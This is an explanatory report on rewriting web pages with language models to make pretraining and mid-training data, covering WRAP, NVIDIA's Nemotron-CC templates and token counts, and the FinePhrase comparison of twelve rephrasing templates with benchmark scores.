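# Rephrasing web text with language models for pretraining and mid-training

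## What rephrasing web text means and where it enters training

Rephrasing means using a language model (the rewriter model) to rewrite existing documents, usually web pages, as training text for another model (the student model). The rewrite may keep the document's format or change it. A developer sends millions of pages to the rewriter model, each with the same instruction, such as to turn the page into questions and answers or an encyclopedia entry, and trains the student model partly on the results. A method named WRAP provided an early demonstration in 2024. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, describe synthetic data, the wider class of machine-written text that includes rephrased pages, as a standard component of training.

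### Tokens, crawls and the stages of training

A language model processes text as tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones, and developers measure training data in tokens. Training starts with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token across trillions of tokens. Much of that text comes from web crawls, which are bulk downloads of public pages. Common Crawl, a non-profit, has published its crawls for more than a decade, and many open training sets start from them.

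A web crawl contains a lot of material that is not worth training on, such as menus, advertisements and spam. Developers therefore run a quality classifier, which scores each page, and keep the pages above some threshold. Niklaus and colleagues use the FineWeb-Edu classifier, which scores pages from 0 to 5 for educational value, and treat 4 and 5 as high quality and 0 and 1 as low. NVIDIA, which trains the Nemotron models, sorts pages into quality buckets and trains on the medium, medium-high and high ones. Classifiers make mistakes, however. In *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), NVIDIA reports that its classifiers had given high scores to some translated small talk and advertisements, which its staff discovered only after training had begun. For the released data, NVIDIA ran one more filter, which removed about 10.6 percent of the tokens.

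A model that has only been pretrained continues text but does not reliably carry out requests. Instruction tuning teaches it to carry them out by training it further on requests paired with good responses. A rewriter model needs this training because its prompt is a request to rephrase a text.

Many developers now add a mid-training stage between pretraining and instruction tuning that uses a smaller and more selective mix of data. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, describes this stage as further training on more strictly filtered web pages and specialised high-quality data, much of it synthetic. Mid-training for the successor model, described in *Olmo 3* (2025), used 100 billion tokens, including 22.4 billion from high-quality web pages and 10.7 billion of synthetic mathematics.

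Developers draw the boundaries between training stages differently. NVIDIA divides its main run into two phases and calls both pretraining, although the second uses mainly high-quality data. *K2-Horizon* (2026) does not separate mid-training from the training that follows it. Readers therefore learn little from a claim that a developer uses rephrased text "in pretraining" or "in mid-training" unless it includes token counts.

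### How rephrasing differs from filtering and from free generation

Rephrasing changes the wording of a web page and is meant to keep its content, whereas filtering only selects which pages to use. The fidelity of a rephrased text is the degree to which it keeps the facts of its source and adds none. A developer can also ask a model to write about a topic from its own knowledge, with no source page. In *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), SK Telecom, the Korean telephone company, generates synthetic data with separate pipelines, one starting from a collection of seed documents and the other from topics. Niklaus and colleagues draw the same distinction when they answer worries about training on model output. Every text in their dataset starts from a web page, and none comes from repeatedly sampling a model with the same prompt. Putting a page in the prompt carries the variety of the web into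 the output, at least in subject matter, while without a page the variety has to come from the generating model.

Some methods are borderline cases of rephrasing. Translation keeps the content but changes every word, and NVIDIA uses it alongside rephrasing. In *WRAP++*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) give a model two linked Wikipedia articles and ask for questions that need both, which yields comparisons that neither article contains. For one science dataset, NVIDIA had a model write a difficult question inspired by a passage, told it that the question must make sense without the passage, and then had the question answered without the passage. Developers call all of this "synthetic", so a figure for synthetic text is at best an upper limit on the amount of rephrased text.

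Developers rephrase web text mainly because good text is scarce. Niklaus and colleagues write that the volume of available web text is levelling off and that attention has moved from quantity to quality. Stricter filtering makes the shortage worse. Developers can train on the good pages several times, but Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that repeated text works almost as well as fresh text only for up to about four passes, and that further passes add less and less. Rephrasing offers a way around this because the model trains on the same content in new words. NVIDIA says it rephrased text for Nemotron 3 Nano to expand its stock of unique high-quality tokens.

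Developers also rephrase text to change its form, because they believe a model learns more per token from a clear explanation or a question with its answer than from a rambling page.

However, rewriting does not make the supply of text unlimited. Zhou and colleagues started with 8.4 billion tokens of English Wikipedia. They generated about 5.4 billion tokens by turning single articles into questions and answers with the original WRAP recipe, and additional prompts designed to extract information exhaustively raised the total to 17.4 billion. They attribute the limit to the finite number of facts on a page. Their own method, which pairs articles, produced about 82.7 billion tokens from the same source, but it goes beyond plain rephrasing.

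### The steps from web page to training text

Suppose a forum post explains how to remove limescale from a kettle. A quality classifier gives it a good score, and the developer adds it to the source data, the set of pages that go to the rewriter model. If the post is long, a program cuts it into segments, each within a token limit, and the model rewrites them one at a time. Developers can avoid this by choosing short pages. For the translations into Indian languages in *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA used only documents of fewer than 4,096 tokens and translated each one whole.

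Next, the program pastes the post into a prompt template, a fixed instruction with a slot for the document. One template from Niklaus and colleagues includes the words "Rewrite the document as a clear, step-by-step tutorial". The rewriter model then writes the tutorial one token at a time, drawing each at random from candidates with different probabilities. Two settings, temperature and top-p, control how often the model picks less likely tokens and whether it can pick them at all. Because the draw is random, the same post and template can produce different tutorials.

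Post-processing scripts then strip fixed phrases such as an opening "Here is the tutorial", drop outputs that are too short or malformed, and join the segments again. How many errors such scripts can catch depends on the material. When NVIDIA used a model to rewrite Python programs, the company checked each new file for syntax errors and compared code quality with a standard tool. No equivalent check exists for a tutorial on kettles, so if the rewriter model doubles the amount of vinegar, the text still passes because it is well formed. Some developers accept this openly. The K2-Horizon team, for example, counts "no verification in many pipelines" among the principles of its data work.

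Finally, the developer mixes the rewritten text with original text, called mix-in data, and trains the student model on the blend.

Each run applies the same template to every page. To build FinePhrase, an open dataset, Niklaus and colleagues used four templates to produce 1.35 billion texts with 486 billion tokens, or roughly 340 million texts per template. People can check only a sample of this output. NVIDIA's reviewers for the Indian languages read samples, and their findings help improve the prompts and automatic checks, but no one reads most documents before the student model trains on them. Any pattern that a template requires or fails to prevent can therefore recur across hundreds of millions of texts.

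### Which developers report using rephrased text

NVIDIA publishes unusually detailed figures on its rephrasing, which goes back to Nemotron-CC, a web dataset for which it generated about two trillion tokens. The August 2025 dataset card, NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Pre-Training-Dataset-v1 Release*, reports that the second version of Nemotron-CC contains 1,629.1 billion tokens from Mistral-Nemo-12B-Instruct, 879.1 billion from Qwen3-30B-A3B, and 3,359.8 billion that involved no language model. Language models therefore wrote about 43 percent of the dataset, including some 558 billion tokens of question-and-answer text translated into other languages.

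Until then, NVIDIA had rephrased only the pages in its high-quality bucket. For Nemotron 3 Nano, which was pretrained on 25 trillion tokens, it also applied five templates to the medium-high bucket across 110 Common Crawl snapshots, producing 2.1 trillion new tokens. NVIDIA used Qwen3-30B-A3B for all rephrasing of general web pages. The larger models followed the same recipe. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) again lists rewritten versions of the medium-high and high buckets as separate categories in its data mixture. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports that web pages, original and rephrased together, make up about 49 percent of the first phase of pretraining and 38 percent of the second, or about 9 trillion tokens across phases of about 15 and 5 trillion.

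The largest single amount comes from a smaller company, Arcee AI, which trained its model Trinity Large on 17 trillion tokens. An outside firm, DatologyAI, curated all of the pretraining data. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) reports that DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion synthetic tokens. About 6.5 trillion of these were rephrased web text, about 1 trillion were multilingual text made with similar methods, and 800 billion were code. The data section does not give the share of Trinity Large's training data that was synthetic, the rewriter model or the templates. DatologyAI used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the rewriter in the experiments in *BeyondWeb* (2025), whose method the Trinity work builds on, but it may have used a different model for Trinity.

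Trinity's pretraining corpus includes rephrased text from the start, and mid-training consists of shifting the mix over three phases towards code, mathematics, science and better pages. Other developers have tested rephrased text separately, late in training, with differing results. NVIDIA had Qwen3-30B-A3B write questions from factual statements in Wikipedia articles and added the questions during the last 100 billion tokens of a test run. Accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, rose from 40.24 to 50.16 percent.

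*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), which describes Steerling-8B, reports no such gain from rephrasing ordinary web pages. The team continued training from one checkpoint in three runs of 10 billion tokens each, using real pages, question-and-answer versions of the same documents, and a mixture. All three runs used the same base of mathematics data. The average benchmark score was 0.373 before this stage and 0.440, 0.441 and 0.439 after it, respectively. The team chose the real pages because they did slightly better on a knowledge test (0.376 against 0.370) and on school mathematics (0.441 against 0.426), but gaps of that size between single runs could easily be noise. The results are also hard to compare with NVIDIA's, because NVIDIA's questions came from an encyclopedia and targeted the skill that the test measures.

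Other developers also train on NVIDIA's rephrased text, because the company releases most of it. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) takes most of its web data from three versions of Nemotron-CC. It repeats the best original pages and the synthetic sets for several passes and leaves out the large medium-quality pools. The wording of an NVIDIA template can therefore affect a model that NVIDIA had no part in training.

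Other public figures are less detailed. Zhou and colleagues report that Microsoft's Phi-4 used 40 percent synthetic data in pretraining, a figure that covers all kinds of synthetic text. They also list Alibaba's Qwen3 as a user of synthetic data but don't give an amount. Moonshot AI has reported an experiment with rephrasing for its Kimi K2 model. SK Telecom says only that it generated A.X K2's new synthetic data with open-source models and models of its own.

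All of these developers release model weights. Closed laboratories, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, keep the weights of their leading models private and disclose much less about training data. Their system cards and model cards typically describe the data by broad origin, such as public web pages, licensed material, user data and, in some cases, model-generated text. That last category may or may not include rephrased web pages. The cards usually do not name a rewriter model, include a prompt template or give a token count for rephrased text. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the cards whether these laboratories rephrase web text for pretraining, how much they rephrase, or what instructions they use.

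## How WRAP and Nemotron-CC turn a web page into training text

WRAP (Web Rephrase Augmented Pre-training) and Nemotron-CC are early rephrasing procedures that became reference points because their developers published the prompt templates, length limits, clean-up rules and test results. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Apple released WRAP in January 2024. Later that year, NVIDIA adopted one of WRAP's templates for Nemotron-CC, wrote four more, and applied all five to hundreds of billions of tokens from Common Crawl.

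### WRAP's procedure

For WRAP, Maini, Seto and colleagues (2024, *Rephrasing the Web*) rewrote web pages both as encyclopedia-like prose and as questions and answers. They chose the first style because developers had noticed, though mostly anecdotally, that models improved when good text such as Wikipedia got extra weight in training. The second was chosen because web pages contain little question-and-answer text, although answering questions is a common use of language models. They also tried one very simple style and one very difficult one.

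WRAP took its source text from C4, an older cleaned extract of Common Crawl with about 170 billion tokens, and rephrased it with Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model. The team argued that a model of this size was enough because the page supplies the facts and the model only restates them. Earlier projects that generated textbooks from scratch had needed the much more expensive GPT-3.5 as a source of knowledge.

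Each of the four templates is only a sentence or two long. The easy one calls for "a very small vocabulary and extremely simple sentences that a toddler will understand". The medium one calls for a paraphrase "in high quality English language as in sentences on Wikipedia". The hard one calls for terse, abstruse language, with rare words in place of simple ones. The last instructs the model to convert the paragraph into a conversational format with repeated "Question:" and "Answer:" tags. No template instructs the model to keep every fact or avoid adding new ones. Three imply this only through the word "paraphrase", which the question-and-answer template doesn't contain.

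The team chose the wording of the medium template by trial and error, comparing the output of mid-sized models with that of GPT-4. The paper's appendix prints the template with the phrase "a diverse paraphrase", while the main text leaves out "diverse".

WRAP limits each text to 300 tokens, or a little over 200 English words, because the team observed that information was lost when a model rephrased more than that at once. A 1,500-word article therefore becomes about seven requests. The model rephrases each piece separately, so it cannot identify what a pronoun refers to if the noun is in the previous piece.

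A clean-up function then checks the first sentence of each output for phrases such as "Here's a paraphrase" or "high-quality English". If the phrase comes before a colon or a paragraph break, the function deletes everything up to that point. If it finds the phrase but no place to cut, it discards the whole output. After inspecting samples by hand, the team put the rate of leftover introductions below 0.1 percent. That figure does not cover mistakes in the content.

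Finally, the team mixed rephrased and original text in a 1:1 ratio. They kept the original text because rephrased text is clean, and a student model also has to handle the typos and odd formatting that users produce.

### WRAP's results and their cost

WRAP's main experiment trained student models with 1.3 billion parameters for 300 billion tokens each. The WRAP model trained on half of C4, about 85 billion tokens, plus an equal amount of question-and-answer rephrasings of the same pages. Its scores are averages over three runs. The baselines included models trained on C4 alone, models trained on RefinedWeb (a more strictly filtered web corpus), and TinyLlama, a public model of similar size trained for three passes over a trillion tokens.

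| Training text | Eight general tests, average | Five specialised tests, average |
|---|---|---|
| Half of C4 (85 billion tokens) | 47.4 | 43.1 |
| All of C4 (170 billion) | 47.3 | 43.5 |
| RefinedWeb (320 billion) | 47.5 | 44.3 |
| TinyLlama's data (1 trillion) | 47.4 | 45.6 |
| Rephrasings only (from 85 billion) | 49.4 | 45.0 |
| Rephrasings and C4 (from 85 billion) | 49.4 | 45.5 |

Doubling the C4 data made no difference on the general tests, while adding rephrasings of pages already in the model's training data raised the average by two points. Two of the eight tests account for 15.1 of the 17.0 points gained in total. Compared with the model trained on all of C4, the WRAP model gained 8.0 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and 7.1 on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. It did slightly worse on three others. BoolQ scores were also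 unstable in this experiment, since the model trained on half of C4 scored 59.1 and the one trained on all of C4 scored only 54.2.

Maini and colleagues suspect that the TruthfulQA gain arises because an instruction-tuned model corrects misconceptions as it rephrases. They also conclude from the specialised tests that rephrasing cannot give a student model new knowledge and only helps it learn faster. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if the rewriter model corrects a page, the student model learns something that the page did not contain.

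The paper's best-known claim is that WRAP makes pretraining about three times faster, meaning that the student model needs about a third of the computation to reach the same accuracy. The paper also reports perplexity on the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources. Perplexity is lower when a model predicts unseen text better. The abstract reports an average improvement of more than 10 percent, but the results section reports 50 percent, so the accuracy scores are safer to cite. On C4, the WRAP model predicted text slightly worse than the model trained only on C4.

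The threefold speed-up does not count the GPU time spent on rewriting. Generating 85 billion tokens took about 25,000 GPU hours. The WRAP paper estimates 6,000 hours for training one 1.3-billion-parameter model, although the throughput it quotes implies nearly 10,700. By either figure, rewriting took more GPU time than the whole training run. For a model ten times larger, the paper estimates 30,000 hours of training. A threefold speed-up would save 20,000 of these, still less than the 25,000 spent on rewriting. The paper suggests using a smaller rewriter model to reduce the rewriting time, or training several student models on the same text to spread it out.

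### How Nemotron-CC sorts pages before rewriting

WRAP started from a finished corpus, while Su, Kong and colleagues (2025) built *Nemotron-CC* from the raw HTML of 99 Common Crawl snapshots. Their choices before rewriting determine which template is used for each page. They extracted the text with a program called jusText, which yielded 28.6 percent more high-quality tokens than a popular alternative, then kept only English pages and removed duplicates. Developers usually also apply hand-written filters at this stage, for example to drop pages with too many symbols. These filters removed 18.1 percent of the high-quality tokens, so the team stopped using them on the best pages.

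Three quality classifiers then score every page. Two were trained on grades for educational value that large language models had given to sample pages. The third comes from DCLM, another open web dataset, and was trained to recognise instruction-style text and popular explanatory posts from Reddit. Each classifier ranks all pages into 20 bands of about 5 percent each, numbered 0 to 19. A page's final score is the highest of its three band numbers, so it reaches the top band if any one classifier places it there.

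The team tested each band by training a partly trained model further on it, and used the results to group the bands into five quality levels. Band 19 became "high", with 553 billion tokens, and band 18 "medium-high", with 504 billion. Bands 12 to 17 became "medium", with about 2 trillion tokens, and the rest "medium-low" and "low". Band 19 did clearly better than all the others, but bands 12 to 18 differed only marginally. The test therefore showed little difference between medium-high and medium, although NVIDIA later used that division to decide which pages to rewrite.

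Nemotron-CC used Mistral NeMo 12B to rewrite pages from the high and low quality levels. Low-quality pages tend to be noisy and full of errors, and rewriting was meant to clean them up. High-quality pages are already well written but scarce, and rewriting was meant to produce more distinct tokens from them. The team did not rewrite the medium levels because it lacked the time and computing resources.

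### The five templates

| Template | Pages | What the rewriter model should write | Input limit in tokens | Post-processing specific to the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia-style | Low and high | A diverse paraphrase in Wikipedia-like English, after a fixed opening phrase | 512 | Require the opening phrase, then delete it; join segments of the same page |
| Diverse QA Pairs | High | Up to eight questions of different kinds about facts in the text, with answers | 1,000 | Shuffle the pairs, keep a random number, append them to the source segment |
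| Distill | High | A condensed version that keeps technical terms, examples and reasoning and adds no claims | 2,000 | Require the phrase "Paraphrased Text:", then delete it |
| Extract Knowledge | High | Textbook-like passages on listed disciplines, without content that holds no useful facts | 1,400 | Delete labels such as "Passage 1:" |
| Knowledge List | High | An organised list of facts, concepts and numbers, without headings | 1,000 | Delete an introductory line and the bullet marks |

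The Wikipedia-style template is WRAP's medium template plus a sentence that specifies the opening phrase. The other templates are much longer and far more explicit about content. Distill has an instruction to include only information from the original, and Extract Knowledge has one not to add or alter details. The question template lists six question types, including yes-or-no, multiple-choice and comparison.

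Extract Knowledge also selects by subject. It directs the model towards a list of disciplines that includes law, business, art, politics and agricultural science, but not medicine, sport or anything domestic. A page about treating a burn may still be included if the rewriter model classifies it as natural science, but the data doesn't record that decision.

Nemotron-CC limits input length for the same reason as WRAP, although its limits are higher. With longer inputs, the model tended to oversimplify and drop detail. A program splits each page into segments of whole lines and discards any single line that exceeds the limit. The template's words also count toward the limits. If text extraction has removed a page's line breaks, the whole page may be one long line and be discarded.

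Post-processing discards incomplete outputs, strips formatting marks and quotation marks around the whole text, and drops results shorter than 50 tokens. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Task Reference* documents these steps for NeMo Curator, the open-source library in which the company released the procedure. For the Wikipedia-style template, the program first drops outputs above 510 tokens, presumably to catch those the model had no room to finish. It then checks for the opening "Here is a paraphrased version:", deletes it, and joins the segments.

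This check takes little compute and shows whether the model did roughly what the template requested. A refusal, a comment on the text or a continuation of the page will usually lack the phrase and fail. Because the check looks only for the opening phrase, it misses errors such as a wrong year later in the output, and it also rejects faithful paraphrases that lack the phrase. None of the other steps compares the output with its source either, and Su and colleagues state that they did not verify factual accuracy.

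The published records of this procedure differ in some details. In the documentation, the Distill template ends with an instruction to begin the output with "Paraphrased Text:", and the program checks for that phrase. The template in the paper lacks this instruction, but the paper mentions deleting the phrase, so the printed template is probably not exactly what NVIDIA ran. An older code reference, NVIDIA's *synthetic.nemotron_cc*, attaches a system message (a standing instruction that precedes the request) to all five templates by default, while in the current documentation only two have one. The message for the Wikipedia-style template describes "a chat between a curious user and an artificial intelligence assistant", wording that NVIDIA also took from WRAP.

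### One page through two templates

Suppose the forum post about the kettle reads as follows (the post and the outputs below are invented):

> Home | Forum | Kitchen. Our kettle was furred up really badly, we have hard water here. Mix 250 ml white vinegar with 250 ml water, boil it, leave it for an hour, then rinse twice!! My sister swears by lemon juice but says it takes longer. Don't try this on an aluminium kettle.

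The post has about 75 tokens, so it fits into one segment. Given the Wikipedia-style template, the rewriter model might write the required opening phrase and then this:

> Hard water leaves limescale in kettles. Boiling 250 ml of white vinegar with 250 ml of water in the kettle and letting the mixture stand for an hour dissolves the limescale, and two rinses remove the residue. Lemon juice also works, but more slowly. The method is unsuitable for aluminium kettles.

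The program deletes the opening phrase and keeps the text, which is just long enough. The rewritten text omits the menu and the exclamation marks but keeps all the quantities. It also omits the sister and states her opinion about lemon juice as fact. The original showed that the advice rested on two people's experience, but the student model is trained only on the confident version. If the template does this to millions of posts, the model is trained far more to assert things than to attribute them.

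The Diverse QA template leaves the post itself unchanged and has the model generate question-and-answer pairs about it. One pair might give "One hour" as the time the mixture should stand, another might answer "No" to whether the method suits aluminium kettles, and a third might compare vinegar with lemon juice. The program shuffles these pairs, keeps some of them and appends them to the original post, so the student model still trains on the menu and the text about the sister.

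The program keeps a random number of pairs, from one up to a limit set by the segment's length. For a segment of *t* tokens, the limit is 10 × *t* / 150, rounded down, but never less than 1. The kettle post gets between one and five pairs. A segment of 30 tokens, the shortest that the current settings accept, gets one or two.

For a 300-token segment, the formula gives a number between 1 and 20, but the template's limit is eight pairs, so any draw of eight or higher keeps every pair the model wrote. If the model writes all eight, the program keeps all of them 65 percent of the time and keeps 6.6 on average. Short segments still get more questions for their length, with about five per 100 tokens for the 30-token segment and just over two for the 300-token one.

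Users can change the 10 in the formula. The default is 1 in the older reference and 10 in the current code reference, NVIDIA's *nemotron cc*. With the older value, a 300-token segment gets one or two pairs, and a 30-token segment always gets one. The paper says only that the number of pairs depends on segment length, so it is unclear which value was used for the published dataset.

### How much text each template produced

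The five templates together produced about 1.87 trillion tokens. The last column of the table divides the output by the source tokens.

| Pages | Template | Source tokens (billions) | Output tokens (billions) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low quality | Wikipedia-style | 403.0 | 336.3 | 0.83 |
| High quality | Wikipedia-style | 451.3 | 372.9 | 0.83 |
| High quality | Diverse QA Pairs | 451.3 | 499.5 | 1.11 |
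| High quality | Distill | 451.3 | 157.6 | 0.35 |
| High quality | Extract Knowledge | 451.3 | 303.6 | 0.67 |
| High quality | Knowledge List | 451.3 | 203.2 | 0.45 |

NVIDIA rewrote 451.3 billion tokens of high-quality pages into 1,536.8 billion tokens, 3.4 times as many. The high-quality level contains 553 billion tokens, and the paper does not explain why the rewriting started from about 100 billion fewer. Rewriting with the one-sentence template from WRAP, which a small research team had written for a 7-billion-parameter model, produced 709.2 billion tokens across both quality levels, more than all of C4 contains.

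The ratios do not measure the share of a page that survives. A ratio of 0.83 could mean that every page became 17 percent shorter, or that the program discarded 17 percent of the segments and the rest kept their length. The published totals do not separate these two cases. Length is also a poor measure of how many facts survive, since a distilled text may keep every fact from a wordy page at a third of its length, and a full-length paraphrase may omit an important number.

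By these ratios, Extract Knowledge produced almost twice as much text as Distill, even though both templates include instructions to keep examples and supporting evidence, and only Extract Knowledge includes an instruction to skip material. Distill's request for a "condensed" version probably explains part of the difference. Extract Knowledge also lacks the check for an opening phrase, which may explain some of the rest. The equal ratios for low-quality and high-quality pages are a little surprising, because noisy pages should have shrunk more if the Wikipedia-style template mainly removed noise.

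The output counted in the question template's ratio includes the source text. If the program had kept every segment, 451.3 of the 499.5 billion tokens would be original web text and only 48.2 billion would be questions and answers. It certainly dropped some segments, so the true number of question-and-answer tokens is higher, but most of this "synthetic" category may well be copied web text. The same caution applies to the second version of the dataset, where 692.9 billion tokens belong to this category. The 43 percent share of model-written text derived from NVIDIA's accounting is therefore probably too high.

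### What Nemotron-CC's results show

To compare datasets, the team trained models with 8 billion parameters for 1 trillion tokens. For each model, 73 percent of the tokens came from the web dataset under test and the rest from a fixed mix of books, papers, code and other sources. The main measure was MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering subjects from school level to professional law and medicine.

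| Web dataset | MMLU | Average of ten tests |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb-Edu | 42.9 | 53.2 |
| DCLM | 53.4 | 57.0 |
| Nemotron-CC, whole dataset | 53.0 | 57.8 |
| Nemotron-CC, high-quality subset | 59.0 | 60.1 |

Nemotron-CC's widely cited gain of 5.6 points over DCLM on MMLU comes from its high-quality subset. The full dataset of 6.3 trillion tokens only matches DCLM, but it contains about four times as many distinct original tokens. This matters in training runs so long that a smaller dataset would have to be repeated.

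The 1.1-trillion-token subset consists of the best original pages and the Diverse QA output. Because that output includes its source text, many of these passages can appear twice in training, once on their own and once followed by questions. DCLM uses different pages and a different text extraction method, and it has no rephrased text, so the comparison cannot show which of these differences produced the gain. The question template also specifies multiple-choice questions, the format MMLU uses.

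A narrower test in the same paper better isolates the effect of rewriting. It compared a model trained on a blend that included the high-quality pages eight times with one trained on a blend where rewritten versions replaced four of the eight copies. With the rewritten versions, the average score rose from 55.8 to 56.7, but MMLU rose only from 53.4 to 53.6. Each result understandably comes from a single model, since one run occupied 1,024 GPUs for about 40 hours. A parallel test with low-quality pages also showed an average gain. On this evidence, rewriting helps a little, and most of the lead over DCLM on MMLU probably has another source, perhaps better page selection. This would fit the mid-training runs for Steerling-8B, in which original pages from the same subset and question-and-answer versions of them gave nearly identical averages.

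NVIDIA also trained a model on 15 trillion tokens, 7.2 trillion of them from Nemotron-CC, and compared it with Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on the same number of tokens. NVIDIA's model scored 70.3 on MMLU, and Llama scored 65.3. Over ten tests, NVIDIA's model averaged 64.7 and Llama 64.2, though Llama did better on six. The comparison shows that the dataset can support a long training run, but it is weak evidence about the effect of rewriting, because the two models also differ in the rest of their training data. NVIDIA did not remove pages that might contain test questions, although it points out that DCLM, FineWeb-Edu and Meta had not done so either.

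*Physics of Language Models* (2026), a study of model architecture, trains all 64 of its models on the high-quality subset of the original release. It cites the gap of about 7 points between that subset and FineWeb-Edu as a reason to keep the data fixed, since the gap is larger than the effect of the architectural change under study. The paper takes these averages from NVIDIA and does not independently replicate them.

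### What later versions changed

NVIDIA released the second version of Nemotron-CC in August 2025, adding eight more snapshots from 2024 and 2025 and question-and-answer texts translated into 15 languages. This version combines output from Mistral NeMo and Qwen3-30B-A3B, so training on it means training on the writing patterns of both models.

NVIDIA first adopted the Wikipedia-style template for low-quality pages, but then dropped those pages from its training. The 15-trillion-token run in the original paper already excluded pages below medium quality, and *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) lists no low-quality category among its web data. The NeMo Curator documentation still describes the Wikipedia-style step as a way to improve low-quality text.

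Besides extending the templates to medium-high-quality pages, version 2.1 of December 2025 added three more snapshots and English translations of foreign-language text. As *Nemotron 3 Nano* describes, Qwen3-30B-A3B translated pages from nine languages into English, the classifiers selected the better translations, and NVIDIA then used four of the five templates to rephrase the high-quality ones. A language model has therefore processed these texts twice, and any error in the translation becomes part of the source for the rephrasing. NVIDIA also applied the question template to about 9 million science documents outside the general web data, which produced roughly 8 billion tokens.

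NVIDIA released no new version of Nemotron-CC with its 2026 models. The data it released with *Nemotron 3 Super* consists of synthetic datasets on subjects such as formal logic and economics, and material for later training stages. For *Nemotron 3 Ultra*, it added synthetic legal texts, new code from GitHub and a dataset aimed partly at factual recall and moral scenarios.

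## Writing the prompt template and what each format teaches

The prompt template determines the form of a rewritten page and which parts of the original survive. NVIDIA's published results combine the effects of its templates and page selection, so it is hard to judge any single template from them. Niklaus and colleagues compared twelve templates separately in the study that led to FinePhrase. They had the same model rewrite the same pages with each template, changing only the template, and trained a new student model on each set of rewrites.

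### How the FinePhrase study compares templates

Each student model has 1.2 billion parameters and trains from scratch on about 21 billion tokens, half of them rewritten and half original. The template comparison uses Gemma 3 1B, a small open model from Google, as the rewriter. Both halves of the training text come from FineWeb-HQ, the pages in Hugging Face's FineWeb corpus that the FineWeb-Edu classifier scored 4 or 5. Other experiments keep the template fixed and vary the rewriter, the source data or the mix-in data.

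Every template has to supply about 10.5 billion tokens. If a template yields less, the team repeats some of its output to reach that total. A template that produces short texts may therefore score lower partly because the student model sees more repetition.

The team tests each student model on 12 benchmarks in six categories, with three solved examples before each question. The overall score weights the categories equally, so the only mathematics test counts twice as much as either of the two reading tests. The scores are not ordinary percentages of correct answers. On HellaSwag, where a model picks one of four endings for an everyday scene, guessing would give 25 percent, but the student trained on the best web corpus scores 9.25. The scores are therefore useful for little beyond comparing the student models.

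Two training runs with identical settings also give slightly different scores, because the initial weights and the document order are random. To measure this variation, the team did 72 training runs with different random seeds, which set both. The standard deviation between seeds was 0.16 to 0.49 points. These runs covered only two kinds of data (original FineWeb-HQ text, and a mix of it with rewritten tables) and four student sizes, none of them the 1.2 billion parameters of the main experiments. At 1.7 billion parameters, the nearest size, the standard deviation was 0.27 points for web text and 0.16 for the mix.

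Each template has only one run. If the others vary about as much as the table format, these figures imply that two templates must differ by roughly 0.45 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. A template and a web corpus must differ by roughly 0.6 points.

### Scores by template

The table lists all twelve templates and two student models trained only on original text. DCLM was the best of the four web corpora tested, and FineWeb-HQ is the text the rewriter model received.

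| Template or corpus | Origin | What the rewriter model writes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math | New | A word problem with a worked solution | 15.31 |
| Table | New | A table, then one question with its answer | 14.83 |
| Diverse QA Pairs | Nemotron-CC | Up to eight questions with answers | 14.58 |
| FAQ | New | A list of likely questions with answers | 14.45 |
| Tutorial | New | Step-by-step instructions | 14.30 |
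| *DCLM* | Web text | Nothing | 13.77 |
| Continue | BeyondWeb | New text that carries on from the page | 13.73 |
| Guided Rewrite | REWIRE | Written-out planning, then an improved draft | 13.72 |
| Distill | Nemotron-CC | A condensed version | 13.17 |
| Wikipedia-style | Nemotron-CC | A paraphrase in encyclopedic English | 13.14 |
| Knowledge List | Nemotron-CC | A list of facts | 13.11 |
| Summarize | BeyondWeb | A summary | 13.01 |
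| *FineWeb-HQ* | Web text | Nothing | 11.82 |
| Extract Knowledge | Nemotron-CC | Textbook-like passages on selected subjects | 11.81 |

The Guided Rewrite template comes from REWIRE, a method that Nguyen and colleagues published in 2025 for improving weak web pages.

Math, Table, Diverse QA Pairs and FAQ beat DCLM by more than the threshold. Tutorial is 0.53 points ahead of DCLM, which could be chance. Distill, Wikipedia-style, Knowledge List and Summarize are within 0.16 points of one another, too close to rank. Math is 0.73 points above Diverse QA Pairs, the best of the older templates. Table is only 0.25 points above Diverse QA Pairs, which could also be chance. Extract Knowledge is clearly the worst.

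NVIDIA's released mixture of all five Nemotron-CC formats scored 13.54 in the same study, but the scores of its best and worst templates differed by almost three points.

Niklaus and colleagues conclude that most rephrasing methods add almost nothing beyond well-chosen web text, which is true when the comparison is with DCLM. Only a few of the twelve templates would help a developer who already has DCLM, but eleven raise the score by more than a point over FineWeb-HQ.

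Templates that are more faithful to the source page do not always score higher. The Continue template has the rewriter model write what might come next, so the output contains things that the page does not, yet it scores 0.56 points above Distill, which forbids additions. The Math template scores highest of all, even though it has no instruction to preserve the page's content and one word problem can use only a few of the page's facts.

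### What each format changes

An average benchmark score can hide gains and losses on different skills. ARC consists of school science questions, and GSM8K consists of school math problems. SQuAD v2 asks questions about a supplied passage, including some that the passage doesn't answer. WikiTableQuestions asks questions about tables.

| Template or corpus | ARC | SQuAD v2 | GSM8K | WikiTableQuestions | HellaSwag |
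|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FineWeb-HQ* | 17.31 | 34.54 | 10.85 | 15.01 | 7.51 |
| *DCLM* | 15.26 | 42.56 | 10.87 | 19.31 | 9.25 |
| Math | 20.73 | 53.81 | 12.36 | 20.30 | 7.68 |
| Table | 22.76 | 47.37 | 11.24 | 21.61 | 7.38 |
| FAQ | 21.57 | 50.20 | 10.85 | 16.80 | 7.70 |
| Tutorial | 21.34 | 45.49 | 10.54 | 17.29 | 7.71 |
| Diverse QA Pairs | 21.56 | 51.65 | 10.91 | 17.93 | 7.51 |
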